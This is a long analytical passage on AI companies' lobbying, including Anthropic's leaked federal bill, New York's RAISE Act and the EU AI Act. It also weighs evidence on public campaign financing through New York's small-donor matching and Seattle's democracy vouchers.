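Lobbying money mostly pays for people who advise officials and draft proposals, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. Busy staff can edit a draft instead of starting from nothing. Whoever wrote it has already chosen the definitions and exceptions. Quarterly filings list the bills a company lobbied on but not the text it offered.

In October 2026, Politico published one such draft, a frontier AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates objected that it was weaker than the main bill before Congress. The Next Web reported that, under the draft, the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Secretly Lobbying Government to Only Shut Down an AI Model*, put the threshold at more than 50 deaths. New York's RAISE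 Act uses the same number to define the risks that developers must plan for, while Anthropic's draft used it to limit when the government could act, which is a much weaker use.

The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) describes how the episode put a company with a reputation for promoting safety on the defensive. That criticism was possible only because someone leaked the text. Issue One describes a similar attempt by Meta to add language to a Senate bill on children's online safety that would have given the industry legal immunity from claims about child safety and privacy.

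Congressional testimony is public, and federal law does not count it as lobbying. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license powerful AI models. Two years later he told the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs, that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. Committees invite chief executives because of their knowledge and the companies they run, and would presumably still invite them if campaigns were publicly financed.

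Companies also hire people who know the officials they need to persuade. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that AI companies recruited people close to the Trump administration in 2025, including a former Trump adviser who joined OpenAI. In February 2026 Anthropic added Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, to its board. Industry leaders also advise the government directly, with Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and the investor Marc Andreessen sitting on a White House advisory council on AI, according to Issue One. Issue One presents such access as something the industry bought, though a president who wants AI built out quickly might appoint the same people without any donation.

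### The channels compared

The table sets these channels beside the super PAC spending already described.

| Channel | Size | Legal cap | Timing | Does public financing touch it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gifts from executives | Up to $7,000 per donor to each candidate in 2026 | $3,500 per election | Before elections | Yes. It replaces them or makes them less important |
| Corporate PACs | Up to $10,000 to each candidate | $5,000 per election | Before elections | Yes, in the same way |
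| Hosted fundraisers | Often six figures | Only on each guest's gift | Before elections | Yes, if candidates must give up private fundraising |
| Super PACs | $79 million from AI groups on 2026 congressional races (Stan) | None | Mostly in primaries | Only by helping candidates to answer the ads |
| Federal lobbying | $41.8 million in six months, on all subjects (Issue One) | None | All year | No |
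| Bill text, testimony and advisory posts | No separate figure | None | While officials are writing the rules | No |

Public financing directly affects only the channels of influence that the law already caps. It could also weaken uncapped channels such as lobbying if, for example, members gave lobbyists their time only in return for donations. Lobbyists do attend and organise fundraisers, and a member who no longer needs private money has less reason to go. But a company with 86 lobbyists has many other ways to get a meeting.

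### How New York narrowed the RAISE Act

New York's legislators passed the RAISE Act soon after their first elections with matching funds, but the governor then had it narrowed. Andrew Gounardes, a Brooklyn Democrat, sponsored it in the Senate and Bores sponsored it in the Assembly. The version that passed in June 2025 would have barred a large developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of serious harm. It applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models.

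Tech trade groups opposed the bill outright. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta, IBM and several universities, ran advertisements against it in the weeks before Governor Hochul's decision. The Verge estimated that the ads cost $17,000 to $25,000. Anthropic took no official position in June, but its co-founder Jack Clark said publicly that he worried the bill was too broad and could hurt smaller companies. Gounardes replied that this "misses the mark", since the sponsors had written the bill to exclude such companies.

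In December Hochul proposed replacing most of the text with the language of California's SB 53. The resulting version dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models and changed the threshold to $500 million in annual revenue, but legislators kept a shorter deadline for incident reports than California has. After Hochul signed, OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the law and called for a federal one.

Hochul did not veto the bill, as some groups had asked, but companies that wanted one template for several states got most of what they sought. TechCrunch reported that she proposed the changes after lobbying from the tech industry. She also had other reasons to prefer California's text, because President Trump had signed the executive order against state AI laws that same month, and a law that matched California's would be easier to defend than a unique one. Without records of what her office discussed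 with the companies, no one can say how much of the narrowing the lobbying caused.

Hochul won office in 2022 entirely on private money because New York's matching programme did not yet cover races for governor. A donor can give a candidate for governor up to $18,000 across the primary and general elections. Matching funds became available to candidates for governor in 2026, but candidates can decline them.

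The payment records of the state's Public Campaign Finance Board would show whether the sponsors themselves had taken public money. Even if both had, it would be weak evidence that the money made them bolder. Bores has a master's degree in computer science and worked at Palantir before entering politics, which could by itself explain his interest in AI. The vote is not good evidence either, because the bill passed both chambers by wide margins, with support from members who had taken matching funds and members who had not.

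### The European Union's AI Act

Most European Union member states give political parties public money, and none has anything like the American super PAC. France goes furthest among the large countries. It has banned corporate donations since 1995, caps campaign spending and reimburses candidates for much of it. Germany also funds its parties publicly but sets no limit on corporate donations. Italy has replaced its direct grants with a scheme that lets taxpayers assign a small share of their income tax to a party.

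AI companies lobbied hard over the EU's AI Act. In 2022 OpenAI told EU officials that its language model GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, according to documents that *Time* published in June 2023. The European Parliament's version of the act that month did not class such models as high-risk by default, although it gave their developers new duties. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in May that the company might leave Europe if it could not comply, but withdrew the threat within days. At the end of June more than 150 executives, mostly from large European companies such as Siemens and Airbus, signed an open letter warning that the law would damage Europe's competitiveness.

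Lobbying came closest to changing the EU's rules for frontier models in November 2023. The governments of France, Germany and Italy jointly opposed binding rules on foundation models (the general models on which other AI products run) and proposed codes of conduct instead. The AI developers Mistral, in France, and Aleph Alpha, in Germany, had lobbied for lighter rules. Mistral's advisers included Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who also held shares in the company. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels, counted 97 meetings on AI that senior European Commission officials held in 2023, 84 of them with companies and trade associations.

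Those three governments took the same position despite having quite different systems of party funding. France, where companies cannot donate to politicians, was Mistral's strongest defender. The most likely explanation is that French leaders wanted a national AI champion, and no campaign finance law removes that motive. American legislators have similar motives when an AI company plans a data centre in their district or they worry about losing to China.

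Despite the companies' lobbying, the deal EU negotiators reached in December 2023 kept binding rules for general-purpose models, with stricter ones for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of those models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $10 billion in revenue could face a fine of $300 million, while SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation.

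European politicians depend less on corporate donors than American politicians do, and the EU has passed a stricter AI law. But the EU and the United States differ in too many other ways for this comparison to support public financing. Unelected commissioners write the first drafts of EU laws, most voters choose between party lists rather than individual candidates, and the EU has few frontier developers of its own to protect. The EU also regulates privacy, chemicals and food more strictly than the United States does, so its AI law fits a long-standing pattern that may have little to do with how European parties pay for elections.

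The later delay shows that lobbying can influence a law after it has passed. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to "stop the clock" on the Act's main obligations for two years. In November the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The European Parliament and the member states both backed those dates. In 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory estimated that the tech industry was spending €151 million a year on EU lobbying, up from €113 million in 2023.

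The Commission said it delayed the rules because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were not ready. That was true, but companies had been making the same argument, so the delay alone cannot show whether their lobbying worked. The postponement left in place the duties on general-purpose models, which had taken effect in August 2025. Europe's experience shows that heavy lobbying can coexist with public party funding and a ban on corporate donations, but not how much more effect the lobbying would have had without them.

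### Lobbying for rules, and lobbying as expertise

Much of what lobbyists tell legislators is useful, because technical knowledge can help legislators avoid rules that are impossible to follow or easy to evade. In July 2024, for example, Anthropic asked for changes to California's SB 1047, including removing a provision that would have let the state sue developers over weak precautions before any harm had occurred. Legislators accepted many of the changes, and Anthropic then wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

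Lansing (2026) gives a harsher account in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, saying that Anthropic opposed SB 1047 and then endorsed the far weaker SB 53. This omits the second letter, but Lansing has a point, because Anthropic has supported rules on terms it could accept, and its amendments made SB 1047 easier on developers, including itself. A legislator reading its first letter could not easily have separated the engineering advice from the commercial interest, since both led to the same amendments.

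Some companies do lobby for more regulation than their rivals want. Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending as more industries shell out* (2025) reported that Anthropic lobbied on the AI provisions of the 2025 budget bill, and its chief executive publicly opposed the bill's moratorium on state laws. Anthropic also outspent OpenAI on lobbying in each of the first two quarters of 2026. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, therefore overstated the case when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". A cynic would say that Anthropic favors rules it already follows because they would cost less careful rivals more. Still, a reform that cut all company lobbying equally would also cut the lobbying of one of the better-funded opponents of preemption.

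In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), the political scientists Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argue that lobbyists seldom change legislators' minds and mostly help those who already agree with them, by supplying research, drafting and vote counts that the legislators lack the staff to produce. If they are right, public financing could affect lobbying indirectly, by changing who is elected. If more legislators wanted strict AI rules, lobbyists who favor such rules would have more allies to help, and companies opposed to them would have fewer.

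Safety groups and AI companies can each offer legislators only as much help as they can pay for. A safety group with a handful of staff cannot draft amendments for every sympathetic office, while Alphabet alone pays for 111 lobbyists. A member who won with public financing and wants a strict bill could still find that most of the people offering to help write it work for the companies it would regulate.

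## Small-donor matching: how it works and what it has changed

Much of the evidence on small-donor matching comes from New York City and New York State. City voters approved a programme in 1988 after a series of corruption scandals. Its match began at 1 to 1 on gifts of up to $1,000 and rose in stages to 8 to 1 after a 2018 referendum, according to *Testimony of Frederick Schaffer* (Schaffer, 2019). Schaffer chaired the city's Campaign Finance Board when he testified.

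### From opting in to the audit

A candidate for state office joins by filing an affidavit, at least four months before the primary, agreeing to the programme's rules. To show public support, an Assembly candidate must then raise $6,000 in donations, including at least 75 that qualify for matching, according to FindLaw's copy of the election law. A state Senate candidate needs $12,000 and 150 such donations, and a candidate for governor needs $500,000 and 5,000 such donations. In legislative races, only gifts from people who live in the district qualify. Where the district's median income is below the state's, the dollar threshold falls by a third, but the candidate still needs the same number of donors.

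New York State also lowered its contribution limits when it set up the programme, by 74% for statewide offices and 48% for the state Senate, according to Common Cause's *New York’s Campaign Finance Program for State Elections*. The lower limits apply to every candidate, including those who do not join the programme. New York City is stricter with participants, who cannot take money from political action committees (including corporate PACs), parties or any group that makes independent expenditures. The city also has lower limits for people who do business with it, $250 to a Council candidate and $400 to a candidate for mayor, and does not match their gifts, as the New York City Campaign Finance Board's *2025 Citywide Elections* explains.

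Participants receive public money in instalments, up to a cap. City participants must also keep to a spending limit, which the city relaxes if a rival outside the programme spends heavily. According to a City of Toronto review, the 2021 rules raised the limit by half once such a rival had raised or spent more than half the limit, and removed it once the rival passed three times the limit. The state has no spending limit, and its participants can keep raising unmatched private money after they reach the cap on public money.

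Finally, the state's Public Campaign Finance Board checks the claims. It has four working days to verify that a candidate is eligible and two more to authorise payment. Candidates can spend public money only on campaign costs, and the board can audit them afterwards and demand repayment. Candidates for statewide office must also take part in a debate, according to the National Law Review's *New York’s Public Campaign Finance Program and the Requirement to Debate* (2026).

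### What a donation earns

With a flat ratio, the formula for a candidate's public funds is:

public funds = min(C, r × Σ min(dᵢ, m))

Here dᵢ is the total that donor i gives, m is the most the programme will match per donor, r is the ratio and C is the cap. The formula adds up the matchable part of each donor's giving, multiplies the sum by r and limits the result to C.

For a New York City Council race, r is 8 and m is $175. A $10 gift brings in $80 of public money, so the campaign has $90. A $175 gift brings in $1,400, and so does a $250 gift, because the last $75 is not matchable. The New York City Campaign Finance Board's *2029 Citywide Elections* lists a cap on public money of $217,778 per election for Council candidates, which the board adjusts for inflation. A candidate would reach it with 156 donors giving $175 each, or $27,300 in private money. The cap is eight-ninths of the spending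 limit, the same share that public money makes up when every private dollar is matched with eight more. A Council candidate can therefore spend up to the limit using only small donations and the match.

New York State matches small donations to legislative candidates on a sliding scale. It pays $12 for each of the first 50 dollars a donor gives, $9 for each of the next 100 and $8 for each of the next 100, according to Counsel Stack's *Payment of public matching funds*. A $250 donation brings in $600 + $900 + $800 = $2,300 in public money, for a total of $2,550. Candidates for governor get a flat 6-to-1 match.

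| One donor gives | Match, City Council | Match, state legislature | Match, governor |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $80 | $120 | $60 |
| $50 | $400 | $600 | $300 |
| $175 | $1,400 | $1,700 | $1,050 |
| $250 | $1,400 | $2,300 | $1,500 |

New York caps public funds at $175,000 per election for an Assembly candidate, $375,000 for a Senate candidate and $3.5 million for a candidate for governor, according to the New York State Senate's *Limits on public financing*. An Assembly candidate who barely qualifies, with 75 gifts of $80, would receive $65,250. But the cap falls to a quarter, or $43,750 for an Assembly candidate, if the opponent is not competitive. Opponents easily count as competitive, because they need to meet only one of ten conditions, such as an endorsement from an organisation with more than 150 members.

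Before a 2025 rule change, the state matched only donors who gave a candidate $250 or less in total, so a campaign lost the whole match if a donor gave one dollar more. The state now matches the first $250 from anyone who gives up to $1,050. Reinvent Albany (2025), a group that campaigns for open government, objected that $1,050 is not a small donation and that a gift from the head of a company with state contracts could now be matched with public money. The group put the match on a $1,050 gift at $2,000, but the state's scale gives $2,300. A gift from an AI executive living in a legislator's district could earn the same match, since the state has no equivalent of the city's rule on people who do business with it. A $1,050 gift still earns only about $2.19 per dollar, compared with $12 for a gift of $50 or less, but candidates now have more reason to look for donors who can afford $1,050.

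High ratios also make fraud more profitable. A false $250 donation to an Assembly candidate can bring in $2,300 of public money. In 2024 federal prosecutors accused New York City's mayor, Eric Adams, of using straw donors (people who give someone else's money under their own names) to collect matching funds. Adams denied the charges, and the Justice Department had the case dropped in 2025, but the city's board refused him matching funds for that year's election. The board also withheld $622,056 from another mayoral campaign in May 2025 because it suspected coordination with an outside group.

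The state's record is shorter. The New York Times found apparent fraud by at least one candidate in 2024, and critics considered the state's checks weaker than the city's (City & State, 2025). The state has since budgeted for a new unit to handle complex audits. These cases show that some campaigns abuse the match and that officials sometimes catch them, but they don't show how much of the money goes to false claims.

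### Donors in New York City

Schaffer told a commission reviewing the city's charter that about 90% of city candidates take part in the matching program in primaries and two-thirds in general elections. The board found that 93% of the city's census block groups, areas of a few blocks, had at least one donor to a city race in 2017, up from 89% in 2013. One donor per area is a low bar, though, and these counts don't show how many of the donors would have given without the match.

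*Donor Diversity Through Public Matching Funds* (Genn, Malbin and colleagues, 2012) compared small donors to City Council candidates in 2009 with small donors to State Assembly candidates in 2010, before the state had matching. About 90% of the city's block groups had at least one small donor to a Council candidate, but only about 30% had one to an Assembly candidate. The difference was greatest in poorer areas and those with few white residents. Council and Assembly races differ in other ways, and 2009 was a mayoral election year, which may have drawn extra attention to city politics. Still, a gap of that size is good evidence that matching brings in donors whom candidates otherwise ignore.

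Michael Malbin, a political scientist at the University at Albany who co-wrote the study, submitted a more mixed assessment to the same commission as Schaffer. Malbin called the programme a major success for Council races but found its results less impressive for mayor and other citywide offices, and noted that small donors became less important in 2017. Citywide candidates need far more money, and a few large donations can supply it faster than thousands of small ones. Partly for this reason, voters raised the matching ratio to 8 to 1 and lowered contribution limits. Schaffer reported that the most common gift in an early 2019 race for public advocate was $10, down from $100, but the most common amount is weak evidence of where most of the money came from.

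The programme's effect on competition is harder to isolate. The 4 to 1 match first applied to a full set of city elections in 2001, the same year that term limits forced most Council members out. Open seats attract more candidates with or without public money, so comparing the number of candidates before and after the match began would attribute some of the effect of term limits to the match.

### The state's first cycle, in 2024

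*New York State's Public Campaign Financing Program Empowers Constituent Small Donors* (2025), by the Brennan Center, which had campaigned for the state programme, compares the 2024 legislative elections with those of 2020 and 2022. It reports that 328 candidates enrolled, 70.5% of those running, including large majorities of Democrats, Republicans, incumbents and challengers. Of the enrolled candidates, 192 qualified for public money.

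| Legislative candidates' fundraising | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donors in the district giving $250 or less | 26,014 | 19,829 | 50,800 |
| Amount they gave, without the match | $2.3 million | $2.1 million | $4.7 million |
| Amount from individuals giving $1,000 or more | $12 million | $19.6 million | $12.5 million |
| Share of funds from those individuals and from PACs, companies and other organisations | 70% | 72% | 38% |

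The donor counts are estimates, and they include someone who gave to two candidates twice. They still show that small-donor participation about doubled.

The rise in small donors' share of funding seems to overstate the change in private giving. The center's best-known finding is that small donors in the district went from supplying under 5% of funding to 45%, but that 45% includes about $35 million of public money. The center's figures imply total funding of roughly $89 million, so these donors supplied about 9% of private money. Large donors and organisations gave about $34 million in 2024, almost the same as in 2020 and well below the $48 million or so of 2022. Compared with 2020, public money mostly added to large private donations rather than replacing them. The new contribution limits may explain as much of the drop since 2022 as the match does.

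Adding public money could still reduce a donor's influence, because a candidate with twice as much money can more easily do without one contributor. But a company that wants a meeting with a legislator can give about as much as before, within the new limits.

The best comparison in the report follows 146 candidates who ran without matching in 2022 and joined the programme in 2024. They gained 13,443 small donors in their districts and lost 11,099 other donors, mostly from outside their districts. Because the candidates were the same in both years, the change cannot be due to a different kind of candidate running in 2024. The center did not compare them with similar candidates who stayed out, though, so the change could have other causes, such as the excitement of a presidential year. Candidates who stayed out continued to get little from small donors, but they had chosen not to seek that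 money.

Candidates in poorer districts received almost as much in matching funds as those in richer ones. Ninety-four candidates in poorer districts received $16.4 million, or about $174,000 each, while 98 in richer districts received about $191,000 each. The evidence that matching brought new people into politics is mostly testimony. Claire Cousin, who planned to challenge an Assembly incumbent, said that running "didn't seem doable" before the programme. The center does not compare the total number of candidates with the number in earlier years.

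### Incumbents, cost and the 2026 elections

*Written Testimony of Marina Pino* (Pino, 2026) reports that more than 300 candidates had registered for the matching program for the 2026 elections by February, with two weeks left to join. In Newsday's *Assembly races bursting with public cash* (2026), Long Island campaign managers say candidates used to rely on a few rich donors and the county party, but now go door to door with a QR code and turn $5 into $65 through matching. In one district that Republicans had long won by wide margins, the Democrat and the Republican had each raised about $86,000 by October.

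Critics argue that matching helps incumbents, who start with more supporters to ask for donations. Some evidence from Chautauqua County, in the west of the state, supports this. The Post Journal's *Local GOP benefits from state campaign financing* (2026) found that George Borrello, a sitting Republican senator, had received $221,557 in public money by late October, against $87,781 for his Democratic challenger. Assemblyman Andrew Molitor, also a Republican, had received $109,188 and his challenger nothing. On Long Island, however, the Democrat Josh Slaughter had taken in $199,000, more than the Republican incumbent's $144,000.

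Incumbents usually lead in private fundraising too, and a handful of races cannot show whether the match widens or narrows their lead. Political scientists have often found that extra money does more for challengers, whom voters don't know, than for incumbents. If that holds in New York, Borrello's opponent could have gained more votes from her $87,781 than he did from his larger sum.

The programme also spends money on races that are barely competitive. In an open Assembly seat in Nassau County that leaned Democratic, the Democrat reported $240,000 in receipts and the Republican $1,400. The state's budget for the 2027 fiscal year includes $116.1 million for the programme, a little under $6 per resident, of which $100 million is for matching. That is small in a state budget of more than $200 billion, but fundraising figures show only part of what the state gets for the money.

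The race for governor shows the limits of matching in an expensive campaign. Governor Kathy Hochul, who had narrowed the RAISE Act, declined to join. Her campaign said that other programmes could make better use of taxpayers' money. Bruce Blakeman, her Republican challenger, entered the programme after winning an appeals court case in May and received the maximum of $3.5 million for the general election, according to Hughes (2026), in *Kathy Hochul outspent Bruce Blakeman by $15M in governor's race, records show*. State Democrats had asked officials in October to withhold his money while they reviewed his claims, but their complaint did not establish wrongdoing.

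Public money made up about 12% of the $30.1 million Blakeman raised during the year. At 6 to 1, it took only about $583,000 in matchable donations to earn it. The Nassau County Republican Committee gave him over $8.5 million, more than twice the public money, while Hochul received nearly $20 million from the state Democratic committee. She spent $45 million and won by 20 points. Donors can get around the $18,000 limit on gifts to a candidate for governor by giving a party committee up to $138,600. The committee can then transfer the money to candidates without limit, as NYPIRG (2026), a public interest group, points out. Super PACs offered another way around the limit, spending a record $61.4 million on state races in the 2026 cycle, according to *Super PAC influence grows in New York's 2026 elections* (Hughes, 2026).

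These gaps matter for AI legislation because governors can rewrite or veto bills. The politicians with the most power over a bill can raise private money most easily, so they have the least reason to join a voluntary programme. The same may be true of mayors. Zohran Mamdani, who took matching funds when he won New York City's 2025 mayoral election, plans to opt out in 2029 (Donaldson and McDonough, 2026, *Mamdani raises $304,000 in first reelection filing*).

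### Small donors and polarisation

Some scholars worry that small donors pull politicians towards the extremes. Richard Pildes, a law professor at New York University, made this case in *Small-Donor-Based Campaign-Finance Reform and Political Polarization* (2019). People who give to campaigns care more about politics than most voters and hold stronger views. Candidates who depend on small donations therefore have reason to seek attention through conflict, especially online, where a viral clip can bring in money from all over the country.

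Michael Barber's *Ideological Donors, Contribution Limits, and the Polarization of American Legislatures* (2016) found that states with looser limits on individual contributions elected more polarised legislators, while states with looser limits on PAC contributions elected more moderate ones. Barber argues that individuals tend to give to candidates they agree with, whereas business PACs give to whoever is likely to hold power. The PAC money that makes legislators more moderate therefore also gives companies access to them. A programme that replaced it with individual donations might weaken an industry's influence but make it harder for the parties to agree, and a frontier AI bill in the US Senate needs votes from both.

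Barber's result, however, covers individual donors in general, many of whom give large sums. If large donors are as ideological as small ones, shifting from one to the other changes little. Figures from Seattle's 2017 elections, which the sociologist Jennifer Heerwig gave to the New York commission, support this. About 10% of registered voters were moderates, compared with 3.3% of people who gave cash and 3.7% of those who used publicly funded vouchers. Public money did not widen the gap between donors and voters. This is modest evidence, because Seattle is so liberal that the data could hardly show a drift to both extremes.

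Programme rules can also reduce the risk. Pildes's concern is strongest for members of Congress who raise money from a national audience. New York State matches only donations from a legislator's own district, so donations that a viral clip attracts from other states are not matched. This rule limits the influence of partisans elsewhere but not that of strongly partisan donors in the district, who may matter more in a primary for a safe seat. The Brennan Center's evaluation does not measure donors' or candidates' ideology, so it cannot show whether the rule reduces the risk.

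### From fundraising to legislation

These New York evaluations counted donors, dollars and candidates but did not examine the content of legislation. The Brennan Center sorted donors by gift size and residence, not by industry, so its data cannot show how much technology money the match displaced, or whether there was much to displace. Even a large fall in such donations would not prove that laws had changed, since legislators might have held the same views on AI regulation without the donations.

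Researchers could start with the 146 candidates who ran both before and after matching began. Many of them served in the legislature in both periods, so researchers could check whether they sponsored different bills, or accepted fewer amendments that industry wanted, after their funding changed. The researchers would need to make the same comparison for legislators who never joined the program, because the legislature was also considering different bills by then.

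## Vouchers: what Seattle's programme has changed

Almost all the evidence on vouchers comes from Seattle, whose voters approved the first such programme in 2015. Researchers now have several elections there to study.

### How a voucher becomes campaign money

The Seattle Ethics and Elections Commission, an independent city body, sends vouchers to every registered voter. Other adults can apply if they have lived in Seattle for at least 30 days and are US citizens, nationals or lawful permanent residents. The commission began mailing vouchers on February 24, 2025, and sent just over 517,000 packets that year, according to its *Democracy Voucher Program 2025 Annual Report*.

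Residents can give all four vouchers to one candidate or split them between several. They can post them, assign them online or hand them to a campaign worker, who can also offer a replacement form to anyone who has lost theirs. Campaigns collected 42% of the 2025 vouchers on these forms, so the programme relies heavily on campaign workers asking people in person.

The commission's *Democracy Voucher Program 2026 Candidate Toolkit* (2025) sets out how vouchers are handled. The commission records each voucher and sends it to King County Elections, which checks the signature. If the signature doesn't match, the commission writes to the resident, who can sign again. Online vouchers skip this check because the website has already verified the resident's identity. About twice a month, the commission sends each qualified campaign a cheque for its newly accepted vouchers. The process takes two weeks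 on average. Residents cannot change their minds after assigning a voucher, and the commission publishes their names and the candidates they chose. Companies and nonprofits may not gather vouchers and deliver them in bulk, so they can't claim credit for a large block of support.

To qualify for voucher money, candidates must collect signatures and donations of at least $10 from Seattle residents. They need at least 150 of each, and more for higher offices. Vouchers don't count towards this total. Candidates must also take part in at least three debates before the primary and three more before the general election, and accept limits on what they raise and spend.

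| Office | Spending limit, primary | Spending limit, primary and general | Most one donor can give |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor | $450,000 | $900,000 | $650, including vouchers |
| City attorney, citywide council seat | $225,000 | $450,000 | $350, plus vouchers |
| District council seat | $112,500 | $225,500 | $350, plus vouchers |

Candidates outside the programme have no spending limit. In 2025 they could take $650 from each donor, and a draft of the commission's *Elections Code Rules* (2025) would raise that to $700 from 2026. A candidate for mayor therefore gave up very little by joining, while a council candidate gave up $300 from each of the largest donors.

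The programme also bars participants from taking money from some donors, including anyone who has spent more than $5,000 on lobbying the city in the past year, anyone with large city contracts, and any party, political action committee or group that makes independent expenditures in that year's city elections. An AI company that had spent more than $5,000 lobbying the city in the past year could not give to a participating candidate, although the commission's list does not include the company's executives.

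Participating candidates can be released from the spending limits if the opposition spends enough. PubliCola, a Seattle news site, reports that in the 2021 race for mayor, Andrew Grant Houston argued that Bruce Harrell had passed the $400,000 primary limit, counting Harrell's own fundraising and that of a political action committee set up to help him. The commission agreed and let Houston raise more, according to the site. A candidate released from the spending limit can raise and spend more private money but cannot redeem more vouchers in that election.

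On October 2, 2025, the commission released both finalists for mayor, Harrell and Katie Wilson, from programme limits (Seattle Ethics and Elections Commission, 2025). Both also reached the maximum in voucher money, so any more money they raised in the last weeks of the race, which Wilson won, had to come from private donors.

### Cost and the 2025 renewal

A property tax of $3 million a year paid for the programme's first decade. Between 2020 and 2025 the programme cost $17.7 million, of which $10.3 million went to candidates and $7.4 million to administration, or 72 cents of administration for every dollar a campaign received. Staff and mailing were the largest administrative costs in 2025. The city has to print and post vouchers for everyone, whether or not they use them, so administration would take a smaller share if more people used them.

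Before the renewal vote, opponents argued that too few people use vouchers to justify the cost, according to Axios' *Seattle to vote on renewing Democracy Voucher Program* (2025). In 2025, 45,773 residents returned vouchers, about one resident for every 11 packets mailed. KNKX (2025), a public radio station, reported that about 48,000 did so in 2021, the previous mayoral election year, so use has stopped growing.

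However, low use is partly a result of the programme's design. KNKX reported that the return rate can't go much above 10%, because candidates stop drawing voucher money when they reach their spending limits. If everyone who received a packet in 2025 had used all four vouchers, the city would have owed nearly $52 million. It had set aside $9 million and paid out $3.7 million. The city keeps unspent money in the programme for later elections.

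The levy that voters approved on August 5, 2025, raises $4.5 million a year through 2035. Ballotpedia's *Seattle, Washington, Proposition 1, Democracy Voucher Program Property Tax Renewal Measure* gives the increase as $1.50 per $100,000 of a property's assessed value. The average homeowner will pay about $13 a year, up from about $8, according to renewal campaign figures in Moore (2025), *New Book Examines Seattle Democracy Voucher Program's Success*.

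### More money, and from more people

Griffith and Noonen (2021), in *Does Public Campaign Funding Crowd Out Private Donation Activity?*, made the first careful estimate of what the programme caused. They compared Seattle's council elections before and after vouchers with elections in other large cities in Washington and California. The method, called difference-in-differences, estimates the effect as:

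effect = (Seattle after − Seattle before) − (other cities after − other cities before)

Subtracting the change in the other cities removes the effect of trends common to every city, such as a national rise in online giving. The estimate is right only if Seattle would have followed the same path as the other cities had it not introduced vouchers.

The programme raised total contributions, including vouchers, by 62% to 100% in the 2017 and 2019 elections, and the number of donors by about 400%. People giving less than $200 accounted for all of the increase. The later published version of the study put the increases at 53% for money and 350% for donors, according to the University of Washington. For comparison, council candidates in 2015 raised an average of more than $400,000 per race from just over 2,000 donors.

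The economist Sarah Papich used a similar method in *The Cost of Public Financing* and estimates that total contributions rose by 133%. Donations of $100 or less rose by 174%, while those above $250 fell by 63%. The share of Seattle campaign money that came from donations above $250 fell from 54% before the programme to 15.6% afterwards.

The drop in large donations came mainly from the rules that accompany the vouchers. Participating council candidates could not accept more than $250 from one donor at the time, and the city lowered the limit for everyone else from $700 to $500. But candidates chose to accept the stricter limit in return for vouchers, and participation rose from 44% of candidates in 2017 to 91% in 2019.

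Public money can also replace private donations that people would otherwise have made, which economists call crowding out. In a model Papich adapts from research on charities, donors who care only about their candidate's total funds cut their own giving by a dollar for each dollar the city supplies, while donors who enjoy the act of giving keep giving. Real donors fall between these extremes, and Papich estimates that each voucher dollar reduced private contributions by 29 cents. Griffith and Noonen's estimates also point to some crowding out, but are too imprecise to rule out the possibility that there was none.

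If the same rate held in 2025, the $3.7 million paid to candidates added about $2.6 million to their campaigns, at a total cost to the city of $5.65 million. That is an expensive way to get more money into elections. For someone who wants candidates to depend less on an industry, though, the loss of private money may be part of the benefit if it came from large donors, and Papich's results suggest that much of it did.

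More of the money also came from inside the city. In 2017, participating candidates for two council seats raised 93% of their funds from Seattle residents, compared with 76% for candidates for the same seats in 2015, according to the Brennan Center's *Voucher-Funded Seattle Candidates Relied More on Constituents than on Non-Constituent Donors*. The comparison comes from an advocacy group, Free Speech for People, and covers only a few campaigns. It is also weak evidence about corporate influence in a city where Amazon has its headquarters, because the company's executives can be constituents too.

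### Candidates and incumbents

Griffith and Noonen found that the programme increased the number of council candidates by 76–86% and that incumbents became much less likely to win. Supporters of public financing would hope for both results, since newcomers without rich contacts gain the most from an alternative source of funds.

However, other changes in Seattle could explain part of the increase. The city moved most of its council seats from citywide to district elections in 2015, and district campaigns cost less. In 2019 four of the seven district seats had no incumbent running, which would probably have drawn more candidates anyway, as happened in New York City after term limits. Vouchers may have encouraged some incumbents to leave, but the comparison with other cities cannot separate those departures from ordinary retirements.

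Papich could not establish that vouchers increased the number of candidates, or even the number of donors. The study's statistical test, designed for a policy that only one city has adopted, makes it harder to call a change significant. The increase in donors is still hard to doubt, because the city has the names of tens of thousands of people who used vouchers, but the increase in candidates is less certain.

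Researchers also disagree about whether vouchers changed who runs for office. Moore reports that the sociologists Jennifer Heerwig and Brian McCabe found that mayoral and council candidates became more diverse in age, race and gender, and that winners were almost eight years younger than before. Yorgason (2024), in *Campaign Finance Vouchers Do Not Expand the Diversity of Donors*, found little difference between candidates before and after vouchers in age, gender, race or income. The largest shifts in gender and race came before the programme began. Part of the disagreement is over whether to count candidates or winners, since younger people can win more often without making up a larger share of candidates. By either account, the typical candidate still earns much more than the typical resident.

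Vouchers seem to have become the normal way to pay for a Seattle campaign. All the winners in 2025 joined the programme, as did 89% of general election candidates between 2017 and 2024.

### Who uses the vouchers

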